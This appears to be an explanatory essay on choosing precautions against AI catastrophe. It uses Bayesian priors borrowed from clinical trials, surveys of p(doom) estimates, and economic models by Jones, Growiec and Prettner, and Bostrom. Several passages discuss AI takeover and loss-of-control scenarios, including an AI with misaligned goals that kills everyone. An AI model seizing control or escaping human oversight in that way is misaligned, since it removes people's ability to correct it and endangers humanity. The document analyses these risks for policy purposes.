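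Real doctors can disagree more than these two imaginary ones. Before another radiotherapy trial, Spiegelhalter and colleagues asked nine clinicians how much benefit they expected, and two of the answers did not overlap. Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues (2001), in *Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis*, found that doctors' priors varied so much that they decided not to use them to monitor their trial. Standard sceptical and enthusiastic priors avoid this difficulty, but someone still has to decide how extreme they should be. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of methods for assessing health technology, says that people should state the evidence behind a prior if they want others to take it seriously.

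Deriving the sceptic's prior from the trial's design can also make it too weak. Researchers sometimes assume an unrealistically large benefit so that they can recruit fewer patients. A prior based on that assumption also allows for large effects, so it takes less evidence to overcome than a real sceptic's prior would.

Checking a trial's data repeatedly gives a useless treatment several chances to look effective. In a trial with five planned analyses, a sceptical prior with as much weight as 27% of the full sample keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the conventional limit. Statisticians who reject Bayesian methods can therefore accept the same stopping rule as those who use them.

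### Working backwards to the prior

In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good suggested working backwards from a test result to the break-even prior, as the previous section did. His example was extrasensory perception. Suppose someone guesses a series of random digits, and a person with the ability would always be right. Each correct guess then has a likelihood ratio of 10. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still reject the ability, but after 20, anyone whose prior odds were above 1 in 10²⁰ should think it more likely than not.

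Good called this the "device of imaginary results", because nobody has to run the experiment. A sceptic who says that 20 correctly guessed digits would not persuade him that someone is psychic is claiming prior odds below 1 in 10²⁰, unless he has another explanation in mind. He probably does, since the guesses would rule out luck but not cheating.

*Methods for Assessing the Credibility of Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Matthews, 2001) applies the same idea to medicine. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) works through part of the RECOVERY trial of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. In that part, 95 of 324 patients given steroids died, compared with 283 of 683 given usual care. The steroids cut the odds of death by about 41%.

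On a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect, the 95% interval for this result runs from L = −0.82 to U = −0.25. A sceptic has a prior centred on zero, and the question is how narrow it must be for the posterior interval just to include zero. The answer is a prior with 95% of its probability between −S and S, where:

S = (U − L)²/(4√(UL)) = 0.57²/(4 × √0.205) ≈ 0.18

To remain unconvinced by the trial, a sceptic must have been 95% sure beforehand that the effect of steroids on the odds of death lay between a 16% reduction and a 19% increase. Anyone who thought larger effects reasonably likely should accept that the steroids helped.

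Held and colleagues also express this prior as an imaginary earlier trial with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each group. A sceptic would therefore need evidence equivalent to a trial larger than the real one. That is a demanding standard, but someone who knew that drugs of this kind rarely have large effects might meet it. When Held and colleagues combined all seven available trials, the necessary prior became narrower still, with reductions limited to about 12%. The estimated benefit was slightly smaller, but the additional data made it harder to dismiss.

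A weaker result is easier to doubt. *p-Values for Credibility* (2017) analyses a trial where the corresponding range is a relative risk of 0.55 to 1.83. A sceptic could accept that the treatment might almost double the chance of the outcome and still find the result unconvincing.

The method also applies to results that are not statistically significant, such as the benefit found in REMAP-CAP, a smaller steroid trial. Supporters of steroids could treat that result as credible evidence if they had other grounds for expecting steroids to reduce the odds of death by anywhere from 0 to 85%. Such a wide range mainly shows that the trial was too small to constrain anyone's opinion.

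Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people choose whatever prior gives the answer they want. Good replied that under Bayes' theorem a person's probabilities only have to be consistent with each other, and can be written down in any order. The calculation doesn't show that the resulting prior is reasonable, but it replaces a general argument about priors with a more specific one, such as whether there is good evidence that steroids can't reduce the odds of death by more than 16%.

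If no earlier evidence exists, one can check whether the sceptic's prior fits the new data. Under the prior needed to reject RECOVERY's finding, a result at least as far from zero as the one observed would occur only about once in 500 trials. Someone can still hold that prior, but they have to believe that something very unlikely happened. Matthews and Held have each used a version of this check to set a stricter standard for unprecedented findings, with p-value thresholds of about 0.013 and 0.0056 respectively instead of the usual 0.05.

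The sceptic can also ask for a second study. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) proposes calculating the prior needed to reject the original result, then repeating the study. If the new data conflict with that prior, they confirm the original finding.

### Which parts apply to AI

Medicine has far more data on outcomes than AI safety does. Researchers measured the accuracy of the exercise test by comparing its results with X-rays of the patients' arteries. The sceptical prior is also based on past results. Spiegelhalter and colleagues justify it by noting that many, perhaps most, new treatments turn out to be ineffective, and they say this much caution could be unattractive in a field where new treatments usually worked. Nobody has a similar record of how often highly capable AI systems turn out to be dangerous, so optimists and pessimists can each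 claim that their own prior is the natural starting point.

Doctors can also often agree on what to measure, such as deaths or survival time, and say in advance how much improvement they would need. If they reject a useful drug, a later trial can correct the mistake. This makes it reasonable to stop a trial when the enthusiast still sees a 1.6% chance of a worthwhile benefit. But a 1.6% chance that an AI model would cause an irreversible disaster would be above the 1% action threshold in the earlier release example.

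Waiting is also easier in a trial. While doctors are unsure which treatment is better, they can fairly assign patients to either one and keep collecting data. A company that waits until both its optimists and its pessimists are convinced has to release the model or hold it back in the meantime, and each choice favours one side.

Other parts of the method work for a single decision with no earlier cases. People can write down their prior range before they see a test result, and agree on what evidence would persuade someone at each end. They can also use Good's imaginary results to work out what someone's prior must be. Suppose a developer says that two independent warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would not make him withhold a model, but three would. With the earlier cost ratio of 1/100, his prior odds of danger must be between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 40,000. If he can't defend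 odds that low, he should act on fewer warnings or explain which other assumptions he rejects.

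## What surveys and forecasters say the risk is

Applying these methods to AI catastrophe requires a range of prior probabilities. People have published estimates for years in surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews, but they were answering different questions at different times, and some of the best-known estimates are several years old.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. The participants included 88 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and 29 AI experts. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with money on offer for success. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

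| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The quartiles leave out much of the disagreement. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and among the nonzero answers, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys far more people in far less depth. It polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its general question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. For a version of the question with a 100-year deadline, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024)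 reports the same median and a mean of 14.4%.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. On the general question, the median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as 1% and 25%.

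Only about a tenth of the researchers replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the effect if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. Correcting for this would reduce the share who put the risk at 10% or more from 40% to about 20% in the 2023 survey. The same correction would reduce the share in the 2024 survey from 51% to about 26%. The median would fall considerably, but about a quarter of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more. Non-response bias therefore matters more for estimating a typical prior than the range of priors.

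Portfolio notes that the sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

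| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Self-selected groups tend to give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public debate on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate between 40% and 60%.

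Agreement between sources can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, the same as in the latest survey. The models had probably been trained on published polls, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Named individuals

Estimates by well-known people attract more attention than the surveys. They are also harder to compare, because each person chooses what to estimate.

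| Person | Date | Estimate | Event or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | June 2024 | 10–20% | Catastrophe, after weighing other people's views |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | July 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
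| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going very badly |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | 50% | Extinction, if superintelligence is built |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 50% | Humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | December 2023 | over 80% | Doom, not further defined |
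| Eliezer Yudkowsky | undated | over 95% | Doom, not further defined |

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that Hubinger gave his figure on X after a colleague resigned in protest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Irving's figure from a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. The organisers acknowledge that the series is not representative, because they used their own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety researchers.

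Some of these people have changed their minds. Hendrycks went from about 20% to 80% in two years, which raised his odds by a factor of 16. Christiano's 2023 estimate included about a 20% chance of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term." That suggests more urgency but doesn't give a new probability.

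Hinton is a harder case because he gave two estimates, either of which could go into a prior range. His own impression was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% because other informed people disagreed. If everyone adjusted their estimates this way, the range would shrink without anyone learning anything new about AI, and the resulting consensus would partly reflect people copying each other.

### How far apart the estimates are

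A probability of 0.01% is odds of about 0.0001, and 95% is odds of 19. The range from LeCun to Yudkowsky therefore spans a factor of about 190,000. Since the contested zone is as wide as the ratio between the highest and lowest prior odds, some of these people will disagree about a decision unless the evidence or the costs are extremely lopsided. Narrower ranges are much easier to work with:

| Prior range | Ratio of highest to lowest odds | How many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for everyone to act |
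|---|---|---|
| LeCun to Yudkowsky (0.01% to 95%) | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Median superforecaster to Yudkowsky (0.38% to 95%) | 5,000 | 260 |
| Middle half of the 2024 AI Impacts survey (1% to 25%) | 33 | 99 |
| Medians of the two tournament groups (0.38% to 3%) | 8 | 260 |

The last column assumes no further evidence. It also assumes that each number is the probability of danger without the precaution.

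Replacing LeCun with the median superforecaster narrows the zone by a factor of 38. LeCun's number is also only an upper limit, based on his remark that an asteroid was more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. If the asteroid risk is one in a million, his probability is at most a hundredth of the figure in the table. He would then support a precaution only if a miss were at least a million times as bad as a false alarm.

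Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the probability of doom at 99.9% or higher. Adding him at 99.9% widens the zone by another factor of about 50. This makes it harder to agree to do nothing, but no harder to agree on a precaution, because that depends only on the lowest prior. Supporters of a precaution therefore need to persuade the most sceptical person whose view counts, and opponents need to persuade the most worried.

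Many differing estimates of the risk support the same decisions. A reader of Hanania wrote that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. The reader is right about any precaution whose threshold for action is below 2%, since both estimates exceed it. But a precaution with a threshold of 10%, such as a very costly ban, would be justified only at the higher estimate.

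### Different events, deadlines and conditions

The table treats all these numbers as estimates of one probability, which they are not.

Extinction is a much narrower event than disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process capable of destroying global institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors, who would be spread across the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. People could also survive but lose all control over their future. AI Impacts counts that outcome but the tournament's extinction question does not, which could explain some of the gap between their results.

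Estimates are often high when the bar for harm is low. In the 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert put the probability at 62%. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using an intermediate bar of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A lower bar raises the probability, p, but reduces the harm from a miss, M. A threshold calculated with p from one definition and M from another is meaningless.

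Estimates also depend on the deadline. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. Hubinger's 10% covers a single decade, so he disagrees with that group more than a comparison with their 3% for 2100 suggests.

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the event stays the same. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events to guide them. Experts may be less suggestible, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports large framing effects among them too. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better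 and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

The most important difference between estimates is whether they assume that someone builds very powerful AI. If weaker systems pose no risk of catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is the probability that someone builds very powerful AI this century multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Two people might both think such AI would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one might put the chance that someone builds it at 90% and the other at 5%. Their overall estimates would then be 36% and 2%, although they agree about how dangerous the technology would be.

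The right number depends on when the precaution imposes a burden. Suppose a law would require an outside inspection before anyone switches on such a system. If nobody ever builds one, the law imposes almost no burden. The expected loss is q × (1 − c) × F with the law and q × c × M without it. When we compare the two, q cancels, and the law is worthwhile if c > F/(F + M). Both people should therefore compare 40% with this threshold, and they will reach the same answer if they agree on F and M.

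A research programme that starts today is different, because someone has to pay for it even if nobody builds the system. If it costs C and would prevent damage D, it is worthwhile when the overall estimate, q × c, is greater than C/D. The highest cost that the person with an overall estimate of 2% could justify is therefore one-eighteenth of what the person with 36% could justify.

A law that takes effect only when AI reaches some level of capability can therefore avoid much of the argument about timelines, but that level is hard to define. When asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, forecasters put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which they thought too weak a definition to guide policy.

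Estimates also differ in what they assume about how people will respond. Another of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasts already assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes an estimate of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. An estimate that assumes no such response is closer to what the threshold formula requires.

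### Why the estimates stay apart

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. But few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, according to its organisers, even though they had months of debate and a financial incentive to persuade each other.

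The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the causes of the disagreement. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of that follow-up, many of the disputes came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. In a possible example from the 2026 panel's written answers, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident of this. They disagreed more about governments than about AI, so testing an AI system would do little to settle the matter.

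The median superforecaster in 2022 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29 to move from 0.38% to 10%. The median AI expert, starting at 3%, would need a ratio of about 3.6. Neither ratio is impossibly large. But a serious accident may push people further apart, because someone who thinks that society reliably corrects its mistakes may see it as the start of that correction, while someone else sees it as a sign of worse to come.

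### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that private organisations may find forecasts of AI catastrophe useful, but object to governments using them to justify restrictions. They think a forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic needs past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good predictions, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these.

Insurers can predict car accidents from data on similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI in a similar way, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these how likely anyone is to develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can fill a gap in the data, as it does for asteroids. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts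 they have seen, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

A forecaster's track record is also little help in judging her estimates of very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one of whom always knows the true probability of an event. The other gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%, so she may say 1% when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events are nearly the same. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

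They also suspect the errors mostly go in one direction. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. Later forecasters may also anchor on published medians, so estimates converge without new evidence.

A common reply is that people can sensibly assign probabilities to events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object to these particular forecasts because the evidence behind them is so weak.

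A reader of their essay made a more serious objection, which was that uncertainty also weakens their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their answer, in effect, is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about the harm of a false alarm and who should bear it, but it does not make danger any less probable. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, a government that rejects it is still acting as if the risk were below 1%.

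The unreliability is harmless for any decision whose threshold is above 1%, because the two forecasters' estimates differ only when both are at or below that level. If a ban on AI development were worthwhile only when the risk was above 20%, a government would get the same advice from either forecaster. The choice of forecaster would matter for a small precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, which the cautious forecaster would always recommend and the accurate one would sometimes reject.

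## Economic models of whether to build transformative AI

Never building very powerful AI, as a precaution, would be a huge sacrifice, because humanity would lose whatever good the technology could have done. A few economists have tried to calculate how high the risk of extinction from AI would have to be to justify that sacrifice.

They imagine a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf. If the planner refuses the technology, the economy keeps growing at about 2% a year and the future has a total value of W₀. If the planner builds it and all goes well, the economy grows much faster and the future has a higher value, W₁. But there is a probability p that everyone dies at once, which makes the future worth nothing. Building is the better gamble when:

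(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀, or p < 1 − W₀/W₁

The right-hand side is the *cut-off*, the risk at which the planner is indifferent. It equals the action threshold, F/(F + M). The precaution is to refuse the technology, so the loss from a false alarm is F = W₁ − W₀, the loss from a miss is M = W₀, and the threshold is 1 − W₀/W₁. For example, if a good outcome would make the future a quarter more valuable, the cut-off is 20%.

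### What extra wealth is worth

An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists use a number called *relative risk aversion*, written θ, to describe how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person's consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar is divided by 2^θ, so it halves if θ is 1 and falls to a quarter if θ is 2.

If θ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If θ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. Well-being then has no upper limit, and enough growth can outweigh almost any risk. If θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being has an upper limit. When θ is 2, for example, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

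The value of θ determines how large F, the loss from a false alarm, can be. If θ is at or below 1, F can grow without limit and push the action threshold up to 100%, whereas treating a miss as infinitely bad pushes the threshold down to 0%.

### Growth, mortality and the value of a year of life

To compare wealth with survival, a model also needs a value for being alive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives this value from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. These payments imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption per person, which is roughly $40,000.

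He assumes that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers an extreme case in which it makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and cases in which it also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. His cut-offs are:

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

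If θ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6, a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, jumping straight to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would gradually bring them closer to 7 anyway, which halves the largest risk worth taking.

This ceiling does not apply to the benefit of longer lives. Jones's planner discounts the future by 2% a year, of which 1 percentage point is the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, and a constant stream of benefits becomes worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, whatever θ is. The cut-offs for θ of 2 and 3 in the last column of the table are only slightly higher.

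Jones published a version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) give the 2024 paper's cut-offs as 33% for log utility, 2% or less for θ of 2 or 3, and 25% even for θ of 3 if AI halves mortality.

The figure of about a third for log utility depends heavily on how dangerous the AI is. In a simpler model, Jones lets the planner choose how long to run an AI that produces 10% annual growth but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the growth then just balances the risk. With log utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner should never run the AI, because the balance point is five times annual consumption and a year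 of life is already worth six times.

The cut-offs also differ between people. When θ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. They would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, while the average American would accept up to 1.7%.

### Two regions with opposite advice

*The Economics of p(doom)* addresses the same question for AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. Growiec and Prettner assume that growth explodes only after an *AI takeover*, in which AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. In their model, the AI then either shares human goals or kills everyone immediately.

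In their main example, growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% after one, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The middle column below gives their cut-offs, and the last column gives the cut-offs recalculated with Jones's value of a year of life.

| θ | Growiec and Prettner's cut-off | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
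| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

(One passage of their paper gives the third cut-off as 0.0028%, but this is a slip for 0.0028, or 0.28%.)

When θ is 0.7, well-being eventually grows by 9% a year, faster than the 3% discount rate. A good outcome therefore has infinite value, so any chance of it is worth taking. If AI raised growth to only 5%, the value would be finite and the cut-off would be 40%.

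Published estimates run from under 0.01% to over 95%. The middle column shows that everyone in that range should want to build the AI if θ is 0.7, while everyone from 0.01% upwards should refuse if θ is 2. These two values of θ lie in separate prior-insensitive regions. Solving the model's equations for other values of θ shows that the first region ends at about 0.9 and the second begins at about 1.8.

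Between those values, the decision depends on the person's estimate of the risk. With log utility, the median superforecaster (0.38%) and Amodei (25%) should build, while Christiano (50%) and Yudkowsky should refuse. With θ of 1.5, even the superforecaster should refuse, and only people with estimates as low as LeCun's should build. The result that everyone should refuse when θ is 2 assumes that LeCun's estimate is 0.01%. If his estimate is one in a million, he should still build.

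Growiec and Prettner say that the range from 0.7 to 2 comfortably includes the reasonable empirical estimates of θ. All three kinds of advice therefore come from values of θ that they consider reasonable.

They prefer a value above 1, which is what most studies of individuals find. But those studies look at ordinary decisions about income and spending, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it is unclear how such decisions relate to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They also point out that a few political leaders and company executives will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble. Jones suggests something similar about entrepreneurs in his slides.

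### Why one model is so much more cautious

The tiny cut-offs in the middle column come partly from risk aversion and partly from an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of being alive to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

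This makes life extremely valuable when θ is high. A year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 430 years with θ of 1.5, and 47,000 years with θ of 2. At $40,000 of consumption a year, the last figure is almost $2 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000.

The last column of the table assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption whatever θ is. The cut-off still falls as risk aversion rises, but only to 8% when θ is 2. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament (3%) should then build, while someone whose estimate is 10% should refuse. θ would have to exceed 8 before the median superforecaster should refuse too. Everyone should still build if θ is low enough, but there is no longer a plausible θ at which everyone should refuse.

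Jones's value has better empirical support, since it comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, but it may understate what they would pay to prevent everyone from dying together. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people see extinction as worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs.

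### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Growiec and Prettner's cut-off also can't be compared directly with most published estimates, because it applies to the probability of extinction *if* AI takes over, while most estimates also include the chance that AI never takes over. Their calculation assumes that nothing is gained or lost without a takeover, so the probability of a takeover cancels out, as it did for the inspection law in the previous section.

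They show how someone could arrive at an estimate like LeCun's. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds such AI and a 1% chance that it then takes over. If it takes over, there is a 1% chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and otherwise a 1% chance that they go wrong later. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.01%. But the probability of immediate extinction after a takeover is 1%, which is above the cut-off of 0.28% for θ of 1.5. This person should therefore refuse, even though 0.01% seemed well below the cut-off.

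These numbers are Growiec and Prettner's, and LeCun might not accept them. Someone could also reach 0.01% by thinking that a takeover is certain but almost sure to go well, in which case conditioning on a takeover would leave the estimate at 0.01%. If 1% is the lowest conditional estimate, everyone should refuse once θ exceeds about 1.4, rather than 1.8.

Conditioning also matters at higher estimates. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of a 20% estimate, every step has a probability of 50%. The chance of immediate extinction after a takeover is therefore 50%, which is above the 45% cut-off for log utility.

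### When extinction would come later

The AI might also serve people well for decades before something goes wrong. Growiec and Prettner calculate that the planner would build the AI even if extinction were certain, as long as it came late enough. The minimum delay after the takeover is 196 years with θ of 1.5, 42 years with log utility, and 20 years with θ of 0.7.

Few people would accept certain extinction in 20 years in return for rapid growth until then. This could be evidence that θ is higher, or that the model leaves out something people care about. A 3% discount rate also makes a year of well-being two centuries from now worth about 0.3% of a year today, so later generations hardly affect the answer.

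A lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution, though. In Growiec and Prettner's model with log utility, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the cut-off probability of immediate extinction from 45% to 88%, because the planner cares more about the enormous wealth of the distant future. With θ of 1.5, that wealth adds little utility, and the cut-off falls from 0.28% to 0.08%.

Jones finds a similar reversal when he puts more weight on the future. With infinite wealth and θ of 2, the cut-off falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't affect mortality, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. If mortality halves, the future generations that count for more also live longer, and part of the benefit comes from the larger population. In a simple version with no discounting and a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being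 would accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

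In his simplest model, people now have 40 more years to live on average. After a successful launch, they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, their life expectancy is higher with a launch as long as:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This gives a cut-off of about 97%, higher than nearly every published estimate. If AI would add only 20 years of life, the cut-off is 33%. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the 97% cut-off to about 44%, or to 72% if life after the launch would be twice as good.

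These cut-offs assume that nobody can wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that removes some fraction of the remaining risk each year. About one person in 40 dies during each year of delay, so without discounting, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by roughly 2 percentage points or more. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. In this model, anyone whose estimate is already lower should launch immediately. If research halves the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3.4%.

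The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for different starting risks:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

When safety research is fast, people with very different priors want fairly similar delays. Someone who puts the probability of dangerous AI at 20% and someone who puts it at 95% differ by only about two years, compared with almost 15 years when safety research is slow. The speed of safety research, which is also uncertain, can therefore matter more than the starting estimate.

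Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they could study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. The best timing also varies between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose or less time to wait, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch.

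Calculations of this kind are easy to get wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, added the option of pausing. Its author later found that an error in the code had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still quote it in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

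Leaving out future generations has a large effect on the result. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would not count today's ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry, and could accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

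### Where the disagreement goes

Someone who puts the conditional risk of extinction at 10% should, in Growiec and Prettner's main example, build the AI if θ is 1 and refuse if it is 1.5. In Jones's model with θ of 3, she should refuse if AI only makes people richer but build if it also halves mortality. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, she should launch immediately if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, but wait about a year and a half if it removes half.

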